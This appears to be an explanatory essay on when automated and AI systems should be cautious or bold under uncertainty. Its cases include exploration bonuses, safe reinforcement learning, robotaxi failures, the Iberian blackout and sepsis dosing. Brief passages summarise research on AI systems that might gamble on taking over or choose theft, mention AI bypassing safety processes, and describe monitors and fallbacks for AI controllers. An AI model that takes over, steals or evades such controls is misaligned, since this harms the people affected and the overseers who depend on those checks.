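Exploration can also waste the agent's time without doing harm. When rewards are rare, as in a maze with a reward only at the exit, designers often add a bonus for surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what it saw next. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can't predict the next image, so it can stay in front of the screen and keep collecting the bonus.

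*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although in long runs some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. According to the study, a pattern too complicated for the agent's model to learn has the same effect as true randomness.

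The agent here has confused aleatoric uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble can help separate the two, but this can take a lot of data. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead. Their bonus is the log prediction error expected from the previous version of the agent's model minus the log error of the current version. If the error for a new corridor falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. If the error for the television stays at 1, the bonus is 0, even though the television is still more surprising than the corridor.

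In tests with added noise, Hou and colleagues' agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods. The researchers still describe exploration around such noise as an open problem, and their proofs assume that the noise follows a simple bell curve. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes another measure and treats learning progress as an abstract target for which every existing measure is only a proxy.

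Learning progress also differs from the value of information. In the 20-round example, a trial is valuable because its result can change the agent's next 19 choices. But an agent could steadily get better at predicting the wallpaper in the maze without making better decisions.

### Safer ways to learn

In the 20-round example, a perfect simulator would let the agent find out whether an option is good or bad without trying it, which would be worth 4 however large L is. Suppose instead that the simulator approves every good option and one in ten bad ones. Trying an approved option is then worthwhile as long as L is below 79.4, compared with 7.4 without the simulator. A loss of 100 would still be too much to risk, and the designer needs to know how often the simulator is wrong to calculate the limit.

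A small trial has a similar benefit. If the agent can use the new option for a tenth of one round's work, with a tenth of the possible loss, the limit on L rises to 75.8. This works only if harm shrinks with the size of the trial and the trial shows what full use would do. A robot can nudge a box to see whether it slides, but this approach doesn't work for a car overtaking, because the manoeuvre can't be scaled down.

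*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines simulation with a fallback. The agent starts with a conservative policy that is already safe, and learns a model of the world from experience. Before each real action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost of taking the action and then handing over to the conservative policy. If the total is within a safety budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

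Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the forecast is 3 plus a penalty for uncertainty. The agent proceeds if the penalty is 2, for a total of 9, but falls back if the penalty is 4, for a total of 11. Meanwhile it practises inside its learned model, where the same uncertainty adds a bonus to its reward. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the agent needs the fallback less often.

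Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. After training on the real car, the method earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) get similar protection by requiring each plan to be safe under every model in a finite sample of plausible models. They also tested their method on real robots.

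The race-car method needs a policy that is safe from the start, a reset after each attempt, and reliable uncertainty estimates. Its safety limit applies to the expected total cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still allow a rare disaster. The researchers leave stricter limits on particular dangerous states to future work.

An agent without a safe starting policy can ask for help, but Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, it must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Both the rate of asking and the total extra risk go to zero over time if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a sufficiently simple class that the agent knows in advance, and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim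 and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and that are never reset.

Cohen and colleagues' safe agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. Over time, it hands over control less often and performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and earlier agents designed to be optimal in every environment.

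These guarantees assume that the mentor answers every request immediately, which was not the case for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

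## The argument that robustness needs both dispositions

A delivery robot that plans for ten icy stretches in a row never leaves its depot, and an agent that keeps testing every option may eventually destroy itself. Examples like these suggest a general argument for the claim that a robust system needs both caution and boldness:

1. A deployed system meets some situations in which acting wrongly does more harm than waiting, and others in which waiting does more harm than acting.
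2. Any fixed attitude to uncertainty does badly in one of these kinds of situation.
3. The system or its designers can tell the two kinds apart well enough.

Therefore, a robust system has to vary its attitude with the situation.

A robotaxi meets both situations that call for caution and situations that call for acting despite uncertainty. In 2025, Waymo's cars should have waited longer behind school buses and moved sooner through junctions where the traffic lights were out. Some systems don't need both dispositions. A program that files old photographs can always be cautious, because leaving a doubtful picture unsorted does almost no harm. For systems that do meet both kinds of situation, the argument depends on whether every fixed attitude to uncertainty fails and whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart.

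### A worked example

Imagine a delivery vehicle that meets something unfamiliar on the road. It can stop or go ahead, with the following invented costs:

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acting is the greater danger | 1 | 20 |
| Waiting is the greater danger | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the two situations are equally common, and the operator will accept an average cost of up to 5 in each. A vehicle that always stops breaks this limit when waiting is dangerous, and one that always goes ahead breaks it when acting is dangerous. A third vehicle judges which situation it is in and chooses accordingly, so its costs depend on how often it is right:

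| Policy | Cost when acting is dangerous | Cost when waiting is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Always go ahead | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Adapt, right 90% of the time | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Adapt, right 60% of the time | 8.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

At 90% accuracy, the argument works because only the adaptive vehicle stays within the limit in both situations. At 60%, the adaptive vehicle breaks the limit when acting is dangerous and does worse on average than a vehicle that always stops. It needs about 68% accuracy to beat constant stopping on average, and about 79% to stay within the limit in both situations.

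The adaptive vehicle needs to be more accurate if waiting is rarely the danger. If waiting is the danger in only one situation in ten, always stopping has an average loss of 1.9, and the adaptive vehicle must be right more than 95% of the time to do better.

This is a problem for an argument about robustness, because a change in conditions can also make the vehicle worse at judging its situation. A vehicle that judges its situation correctly 90% of the time in testing but 60% of the time on unfamiliar roads would look like the best design until its operator deployed it.

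### Can one attitude produce both behaviours?

Orthodox decision theorists would deny that every fixed attitude to uncertainty fails. On their view, a risk-neutral agent with the right utilities and beliefs already acts cautiously in some situations and boldly in others.

Let p be the vehicle's probability that waiting is the greater danger. Stopping then has an expected cost of 1 + 9p, and going ahead has an expected cost of 20 − 19p. A risk-neutral vehicle goes ahead only if p is above 19/28, or about 0.68. It looks cautious when it stops at p = 0.5 and bold when it goes ahead at p = 0.9, but it is risk-neutral in both cases. The same rule also limits the harm from poor judgement, as long as p reflects how unreliable that judgement is. If the vehicle's judgement is right only 60% of the time, p never reaches the threshold, so the vehicle always stops. Its average cost is then 5.5, instead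 of the 6.6 it would average by acting on its judgement every time.

Designers usually aim to build an agent that maximises its expected score. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that this makes the agent risk-neutral about the score itself, although designers seldom acknowledge it.

A fixed utility curve can also make an agent more cautious as the stakes rise. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is almost risk-neutral about small sums. Yet with the same utility function, it would give up a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million.

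These examples assume that the agent has the right costs. Suppose the designers of the delivery vehicle mistakenly set the cost of going ahead into danger at 5 instead of 20. The vehicle will then go ahead once it is 31% sure that waiting is the greater danger. At p = 0.4, it calculates an expected cost of 3.4 for going ahead and 4.6 for stopping, but the true expected cost of going ahead is 12.4. Making the vehicle more risk-averse would not help, because with the wrong figure, the worst case for stopping (10) is worse than the worst case for going ahead (5).

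The vehicle would stop at p = 0.4 if it considered both figures possible and planned for the worse one. But a risk-neutral vehicle that gave the two figures equal weight would stop too. Misspecified costs are therefore less of a problem for an agent that treats the costs as uncertain than for one that is certain of the wrong figure.

A missing hypothesis is harder to deal with. Suppose the vehicle's model doesn't include the possibility that a burst water main has hollowed out the ground beneath a road that looks intact. The vehicle detects a clear road ahead and an ambulance behind, and assigns a 95% probability to waiting being the greater danger. However it weights the situations in its model, it won't account for a collapse. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could make it stop without weighing those situations, if the alarm detects something unusual about the road. But this fallback works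 only if stopping is fairly safe in situations nobody foresaw, and it wasn't during the San Francisco power cut.

The orthodox objection therefore defeats the second premise as worded. An agent that has accurate beliefs and judges correctly how bad each outcome would be needs only one attitude to uncertainty, even though its behaviour has to vary. So a system's acting cautiously in one situation and boldly in another does not show that it has two attitudes.

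A weaker version of the premise still holds. Fixed responses such as always stopping still fail, and so do some fixed attitudes. A maxmin vehicle that can't rule out either situation compares a worst-case loss of 10 from stopping with one of 20 from continuing, so it stops even when it is 99% sure that waiting is more dangerous. An agent with an incomplete model also needs a way to rely less on its own calculations when they are likely to be wrong, and a fixed rule for maximising expected utility doesn't provide one.

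### The case for fixed caution

A designer who doubts that a system can judge its situation may prefer to make it cautious everywhere, because a system that always stops cannot be bold at the wrong time, as an adaptive system will be when it misjudges.

Fixed caution is also easier to verify. For a vehicle that always stops, a tester has to show that it stops reliably and that stopping is safe. For an adaptive vehicle, the tester must also measure how often it misjudges its situation. To be 95% confident that it misjudges fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, the tester needs to see it handle about 300 of them without a mistake, and the result applies only to situations like those in the test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* notes that controlled tests reveal less about a model's behaviour in deployment if its attitude to risk varies with context.

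Thornley and MacAskill propose making AI systems risk-averse about their own resources, which is a more limited form of fixed caution. They are cautiously optimistic that training could instil this attitude, because a wide range of risk attitudes would be safe enough and trainers can easily tell which answers to reward. An AI with this attitude could still be flexible in its work, since being risk-averse about its own resources does not determine, for example, when a vehicle it is driving should stop.

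Even a fixed level of risk aversion can be too low or too high. An AI that is not risk-averse enough may prefer a gamble on taking over to any payment people could afford, while one that is too risk-averse may prefer petty theft to honest work. Thornley and MacAskill give an example in which an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of being paid $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI cooperates, but one about seven times as risk-averse would try to steal the $10.

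Always stopping also depends on a judgement about which error is worse. In the delivery example, if the penalty for waiting in the wrong situation were 40 instead of 10, always going ahead would be the better fixed policy, with an average penalty of 10.5 against 20.5. The case for always stopping is therefore strongest where wrong actions do great and irreversible harm, waiting seldom matters, and engineers have tested the fallback in the conditions where the system will use it.

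Designers can sometimes sort the situations in advance, so that the system doesn't have to. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an option in which the developer sets a separate attitude to risk for each domain. A financial agent might be more cautious than one that books restaurants, and more cautious with large sums than with small ones. Testers can check each setting separately, and the system only has to recognise broad differences. But this does not help much when dangerous and harmless cases occur in the same domain, as they do in driving.

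### Whose attitude should count?

People who agree about the odds and the outcomes can still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude, which suits an assistant that sends emails in the user's name. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude, and users may be able to choose from a menu, much as employees choose between pension funds.

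The choice between tools and proxies depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter to people. An adviser might secretly stake a cautious saver's pension on a long shot and win. If the saver was cautious only to make sure she had money, she has lost nothing. If she also cared about avoiding such gambles, the adviser has taken away something she valued, even though she made a profit. The first view leaves room for tools that pursue a user's goals differently from how the user would, while the second favours proxies.

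Proxies are also difficult in practice because people's attitudes to risk are hard to measure. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and their answers to hypothetical gambles change with the stakes and how researchers ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in what people actually do and in how they describe their general willingness to take risks. These descriptions are too coarse to set a proxy's risk attitude precisely, but they might be enough to place a user in a broad category.

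If a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive with broken belts, but not to fix them and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that users can also complain about losing a chance of something good. They reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab that show how large the missed gain can be. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 in a hypothetical conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000, compared with about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. Some savers would reasonably accept that risk and others would not. A developer who assumes that avoiding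 the loss matters more than the potential gain is already being risk-averse on the user's behalf, so Buchak's principle needs further justification.

However, the user may not be the only person at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone who is very averse to being late. Their self-driving car might drive 30 mph over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Copying the user's caution about lateness makes the car reckless towards everyone else on the road. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) treats people as at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system and that person could wrong them by neglecting a responsibility towards them. A pedestrian is in this position if the car's owner chooses how aggressively it drives.

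Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers limit the attitudes an agent can adopt, even if it otherwise defers to its user. They do not offer a general test for when an attitude becomes reckless, because that depends on the stakes and the setting. In the delivery example, the loss from going ahead into danger might be 20 for a pedestrian and much less for a customer waiting for a parcel. An agent that considered only the customer's losses could be perfectly calibrated and still go ahead too often.

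### Many copies with one attitude

A human driver rarely faces the same dangerous choice twice, but a developer decides how thousands of cars will make it. Thoma argues that this difference affects which attitude to risk is reasonable. In her example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three people at another. The gamble saves more people on average, but Thoma thinks it isn't irrational or immoral for a human coordinator to choose the certain rescue.

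A designer who settles a hundred such cases at once is choosing between saving exactly 100 people and saving 150 on average. If the cases are independent, gambling every time has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that, from the designer's position, each system should be risk-neutral. This supports the orthodox view for systems deployed in large numbers, even if individual users would reasonably prefer more caution.

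That conclusion depends on the outcomes being independent, and with copies of one system they often are not. Suppose all hundred rescue centres use the same software and rely on the same estimate, so their gambles succeed or fail together. If every centre gambles, there is a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 150, but the chance of saving fewer than 100 has risen to 50%. The designer now faces one large gamble, and caution is as reasonable as it was for the single coordinator.

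If half the centres took the certain rescue and half gambled, they would save either 50 people or 200, for an average of 125. Mixing attitudes would save 25 fewer people on average than if every centre gambled, but it would rule out the outcome in which nobody survives.

Shared caution can cause similar problems, as it did when Waymo's cars all requested confirmation during the same power cut. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite sudden crashes in financial markets as an example of what fast, numerous and often correlated automated systems can do. Using models from several companies may not provide much variety, since *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* found that newer models, with some exceptions, increasingly choose by expected value.

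Variety can also be harmful when systems interact. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article for LSE, Thoma notes that someone responsible for many self-driving cars can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody, while an individual owner must take the other cars' behaviour as given. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Thoma cites, warn that if owners choose their own settings, each may pick a selfish one even though all would prefer everyone to pick a more considerate one. A regulator could solve this by making the considerate setting compulsory, but any mistake in that setting would then affect every car.

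## Transport and power systems: when stopping is not safe

Fixed caution suits a program that files photographs, because its fallback does almost no harm. But a robot in a crowd, a car at a junction or a generator on a power grid can create new dangers by stopping, because the people and machines around it keep going.

### The freezing robot

Imagine a delivery robot in a busy station. It predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids them all. Because it can't predict exactly, it plans around a range of likely positions for each person, and these ranges widen the further ahead it looks.

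Suppose the robot and the people are each half a metre wide. To pass between two people, the robot needs at least 1 m between their centres. If they are 2 m apart, it has 1 m to spare. But if the range of positions the robot predicts for each person widens by 0.2 m per second on either side, the spare space shrinks by 0.4 m per second and is gone after 2.5 seconds. If the robot needs 4 seconds to reach them, it will treat the gap as closed. In a dense crowd all the other gaps look closed too, so the robot stops or takes a long detour.

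Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces it partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which overly conservative predictions together cover every possible path. The robot that stayed in its depot to avoid icy pavements similarly had too wide an uncertainty set. One remedy is to predict each person's movements more accurately. If the ranges widened half as fast, the gap would stay open for 5 seconds, which is long enough. Another remedy is to have the robot ignore people's less likely positions.

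Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that the main problem was instead the robot's failure to account for people's cooperation. Suppose the two people are only 0.9 m apart and the robot needs 1 m to pass. Even if it knows exactly where each would walk if it weren't there, it finds no path. People get through gaps like this because others make room for them. If each person moves 10 cm aside, the gap grows to 1.1 m. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together.

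Their remedy changes what the robot expects to happen, not how much danger it accepts. A robot with the better model enters the 0.9 m gap because it expects the gap to open, whereas a bolder robot would enter while still predicting a collision. This supports the orthodox view that an agent with accurate beliefs doesn't need a second attitude to uncertainty. But the robot can be wrong about cooperation too. Someone looking at a phone may not step aside, so the robot has to keep checking that people are making room and slow down if they aren't.

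Later work gave robots other ways to avoid freezing. In *L2B* (2020), the robot can address the people around it to clear a path. In *Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), the robot predicts where it could get stuck or be in people's way and steers around that area. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult indoor scenes, but the method works only if there is a way around.

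A crowd can also hide the landmarks that a robot uses to locate itself. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* treats this as a related problem, in which the robot must choose where to move and where to point its camera to avoid getting lost. A lost robot may therefore stay lost if it waits, but may recover by moving a little to get a better view.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

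During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars fell back on requesting a confirmation check and waiting when they were uncertain whether to cross a dark junction. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), so the same uncertainty arose for cars in many parts of the city at once.

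This kind of fallback can break down quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a new request joins a queue of 600 and the car waits 15 minutes.

Some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, and clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. This may be difficult for an operator whose software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

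During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and planned to return them to their depots in waves. This was a safer way to stop, since a car parked at the kerb is much less of an obstacle than one standing in a junction.

Waymo has also begun to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. As with the robot in the crowd, better information is part of the remedy, because a district-wide outage explains a dark signal. Waymo is also revising the confirmation checks, which it introduced as a precaution in its early deployment. Whether fewer checks make the cars less safe depends on how often a check used to change a car's decision, and Waymo gives no figure for this in its account.

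The update prepares the fleet for another power cut, but the next emergency may be different. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and disrupt the connection to remote staff at once.

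### The Cruise car that pulled over

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco seriously harmed a woman by pulling over after a crash. A human-driven car had struck her and thrown her in front of the robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi hit her and stopped, but misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. It then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

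Most of the technical detail comes from the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the cause. Koopman (2024) analysed the case using a redacted version of Exponent's report. According to the summary of the findings in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the car correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the car to move off. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

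The car had two fallbacks, an emergency stop and pulling over, and it chose between them based on how it classified the crash. Pulling over after an ordinary side impact is cautious because it clears the lane and moves passengers away from traffic, but it is extremely dangerous if a person is under the car. Making the car more risk-averse would not necessarily have helped, because pulling over would still have been rated the safer option if the software had classified the crash as a side impact with high confidence. The software had grounds to keep the car still only if it also accounted for the possibility that the woman it had just been tracking might be under it.

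In November 2023, Cruise recalled its software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended its driverless permits. According to Cruise, this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash, so the suspension was a response to its conduct as well as to the car's design.

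A car that waits after a collision for a person to check it will sometimes block traffic, as Waymo's waiting cars did two years later. But waiting is a better fallback after a crash than at a junction where the traffic lights are out. Serious crashes are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so the remote staff are unlikely to have a long queue.

### Dependability and security

A protective relay monitors a quantity such as current or voltage and disconnects, or "trips", equipment when the quantity goes outside its limits. Electrical engineers have long called the two qualities it needs dependability and security. Dependability means that the relay trips when it should, rather than leaving equipment running in dangerous conditions. Security, which here has nothing to do with computer security, means that the relay does not disconnect equipment that could have stayed on.

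Changing a relay's threshold usually improves one quality at the expense of the other. Combining several relays can improve both. Suppose each relay misses 1% of real faults and trips in 1% of harmless disturbances, and that the relays make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Real faults missed | Harmless disturbances that cause a trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
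| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two relays, the designer still has to favour either dependability or security. Three relays with a majority vote improve both, because the decision uses more evidence. However, three relays with the same wrong setting will make the same mistake, so voting has the same weakness as an ensemble of neural networks with a shared error.

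These figures also cover only one piece of equipment. On a power grid, a needless trip can change conditions for every other relay.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. It was a failure of automation, not AI. The important decisions came from fixed protection settings, conventional controllers and human operators. The blackout still shows what can happen when many machines follow cautious rules at the same time.

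The cause was excessive voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in proportion to their output, so when they produced less or disconnected, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the European association of grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the following sequence:

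| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes. Operators damp the oscillations, but their measures also raise the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs in many places as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
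| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one plant disconnecting can cause others to disconnect. Five plants are connected to a grid at 434 kV, and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 2 kV. Three are set to disconnect at 440 kV, as the rules require, but the other two are set too low, at 436 and 438 kV. A small disturbance raises the voltage to 436 kV. The plant set to 436 kV disconnects, which raises the voltage to 438 kV. The plant set to 438 kV then disconnects, which raises it to 440 kV, and the other three disconnect. If all five had been set to 440 kV, the voltage would have stayed at 436 kV and none would have disconnected.

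In Spain, many plants' settings differed from the requirements. Power Magazine reports that some plants were set to disconnect at a voltage below the limit in the rules, and that others tripped instantly instead of waiting to see whether a spike would pass. Enlit World adds that some plants measured voltage away from the point where they connected to the grid. Such settings may protect a plant's own equipment, but each disconnection raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

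Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. These limits left too little margin, because a plant could comply fully and still disconnect at, or just above, a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

The blackout therefore supports the idea that precautions which protect each unit can endanger the whole, but with some qualifications:

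- Investigators could not explain every disconnection. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel's first report, in October 2025, did not know the cause of most trips in the group at 12:33:17.
- The disconnections were one cause among several. The panel's simulations suggest that the cascade might not have happened if the grid had had more capacity to absorb reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, identifies overlooked interactions between the oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause.
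- Some of the accounts come from interested parties. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called for a review of generators' protection settings, but the panel also found weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage on its grid.

One of those weaknesses was a reliance on people to make quick decisions. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped lower the voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest because about 21 seconds passed between the transformer trip near Granada and the end of the third group of trips.

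When generation falls short, the grid's emergency fallback is to automatically disconnect some customers to restore the balance. The systems that do this worked as designed on 28 April, but they could not stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain, and it disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications.

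The panel recommended that plants adjust the reactive power they absorb in response to voltage, that grid operators automate the shunt reactors, and that small solar installations stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. Staying connected would slightly increase the risk to each installation but make the whole grid safer. The panel also recommended that operators investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation to find bad settings before an emergency.

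European grid operators had already dealt with a similar problem. ENTSO-E (2013) warned that many small generators disconnecting at the same frequency could endanger the whole system. According to ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), several countries, led by Germany and Italy, changed their rules so that new units would stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. Those changes addressed frequency, but the 2025 cascade came from voltage, which shows that a system made robust to one kind of emergency can still be vulnerable to another.

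### Limits on AI controllers

Guidance on AI in infrastructure is meant to limit what an AI controller can do, so that safety does not depend on its judgement alone. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from several other countries, covers the systems that run physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. It lists risks such as models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the final section of the guidance emphasises human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection.

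Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, goes into more detail. It describes three ways to justify using an AI component that might fail:

- The rest of the system can tolerate any output that the AI could produce.
- Other equipment or people can catch dangerous outputs before they do harm.
- The AI introduces some risk but reduces more serious risks elsewhere.

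The first is the easiest to check. A conventional program can cap the AI's output, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far. The designer then has to show that every output within the limits is safe, including every combination if the AI controls several settings. This doesn't show that the AI is useful, because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator behind the same limits would also be safe.

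If some outputs could be dangerous, the system needs monitors and a fallback. Adelard distinguishes between the region where the system is safe and the region where tests show the AI works well, and recommends operating only where the two overlap. Suppose a cooling pump is safe between 40% and 90% of full speed, and the AI controls it well between 50% and 95%. The controller should operate only between 50% and 90%. A narrower range would be easier to check but would give up more of the benefit of using AI. In practice, the boundaries are much harder to find because many conditions interact.

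Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks whether the AI is receiving the kinds of input its designers intended, a health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs. All three have weaknesses. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and warns engineers not to treat an AI's confidence score as a probability or use it to calculate reliability. Checking outputs is easier when the limits are simple, but nobody can list every wrong output of a complex system in advance.

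The fallback is also hard to design. A conventional backup often can't take over the AI's task, because engineers would probably have used conventional software if it could do the job. The system then has to enter a safe state or hand over to a person. Adelard considers keeping a person involved in key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants, but notes that it may not suit systems that must decide quickly. A person could review a maintenance plan before anyone acts on it, but would have little chance of stopping a cascade like the one in Spain.

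When there is more time, engineers can test the AI's plan before using it. Adelard suggests running the plan on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant. This lets the AI explore bold or unusual solutions without putting equipment at risk, as long as the simulation is accurate enough to reveal a bad one. Adelard expects nuclear operators to use fully autonomous systems only where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

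These limits mostly concern a single system or site. On a grid with many AI controllers, engineers would also need to test what happens when all of them switch to the fallback at the same time.

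## Healthcare: the harm of treating and the harm of waiting

A robotaxi can sometimes park at the kerb when its uncertainty is high, but a doctor can't pause an illness while deciding how to treat it. Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, can leave little time for that decision. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, a severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Prompt treatment lowers the death rate, but treatment can also make some patients worse, as Fatemi, Killian and colleagues note in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021).

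Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department with signs of possible sepsis, and 100 of them have it. Suppose also that waiting for test results seriously harms 8% of the patients who have sepsis, and treating immediately seriously harms 1% of those who don't (both rates are invented).

| Policy | Harmed by delay | Harmed by needless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone at once | 0 | 9 |
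| Make everyone wait for tests | 8 | 0 |
| Treat those an alarm flags | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The alarm in the last row catches 90% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 20% of patients without sepsis. Without the alarm, waiting harms almost as many people as treating everybody. Waiting is therefore a treatment choice that also harms patients, although that harm is easier to blame on the disease.

A weak alarm helps much less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model in hospital use that had an area under the curve of 0.63. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, such a model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its scores followed bell curves, it would have to flag about 79% of the patients without sepsis to catch 90% of those with it. The total harm would be 7.9 patients,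 hardly better than making everyone wait.

### Learning doses from old records

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of septic shock with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they still disagree about the right balance. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Their program, the AI Clinician, learned in four steps:

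1. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and used 48 measurements to sort each period into one of 750 states of health.
2. It divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gave 25 combinations.
3. It counted how often each combination had moved patients from one state to another.
4. It scored survival as +100 and death as −100, then worked out which combination led to the highest average score from each state.

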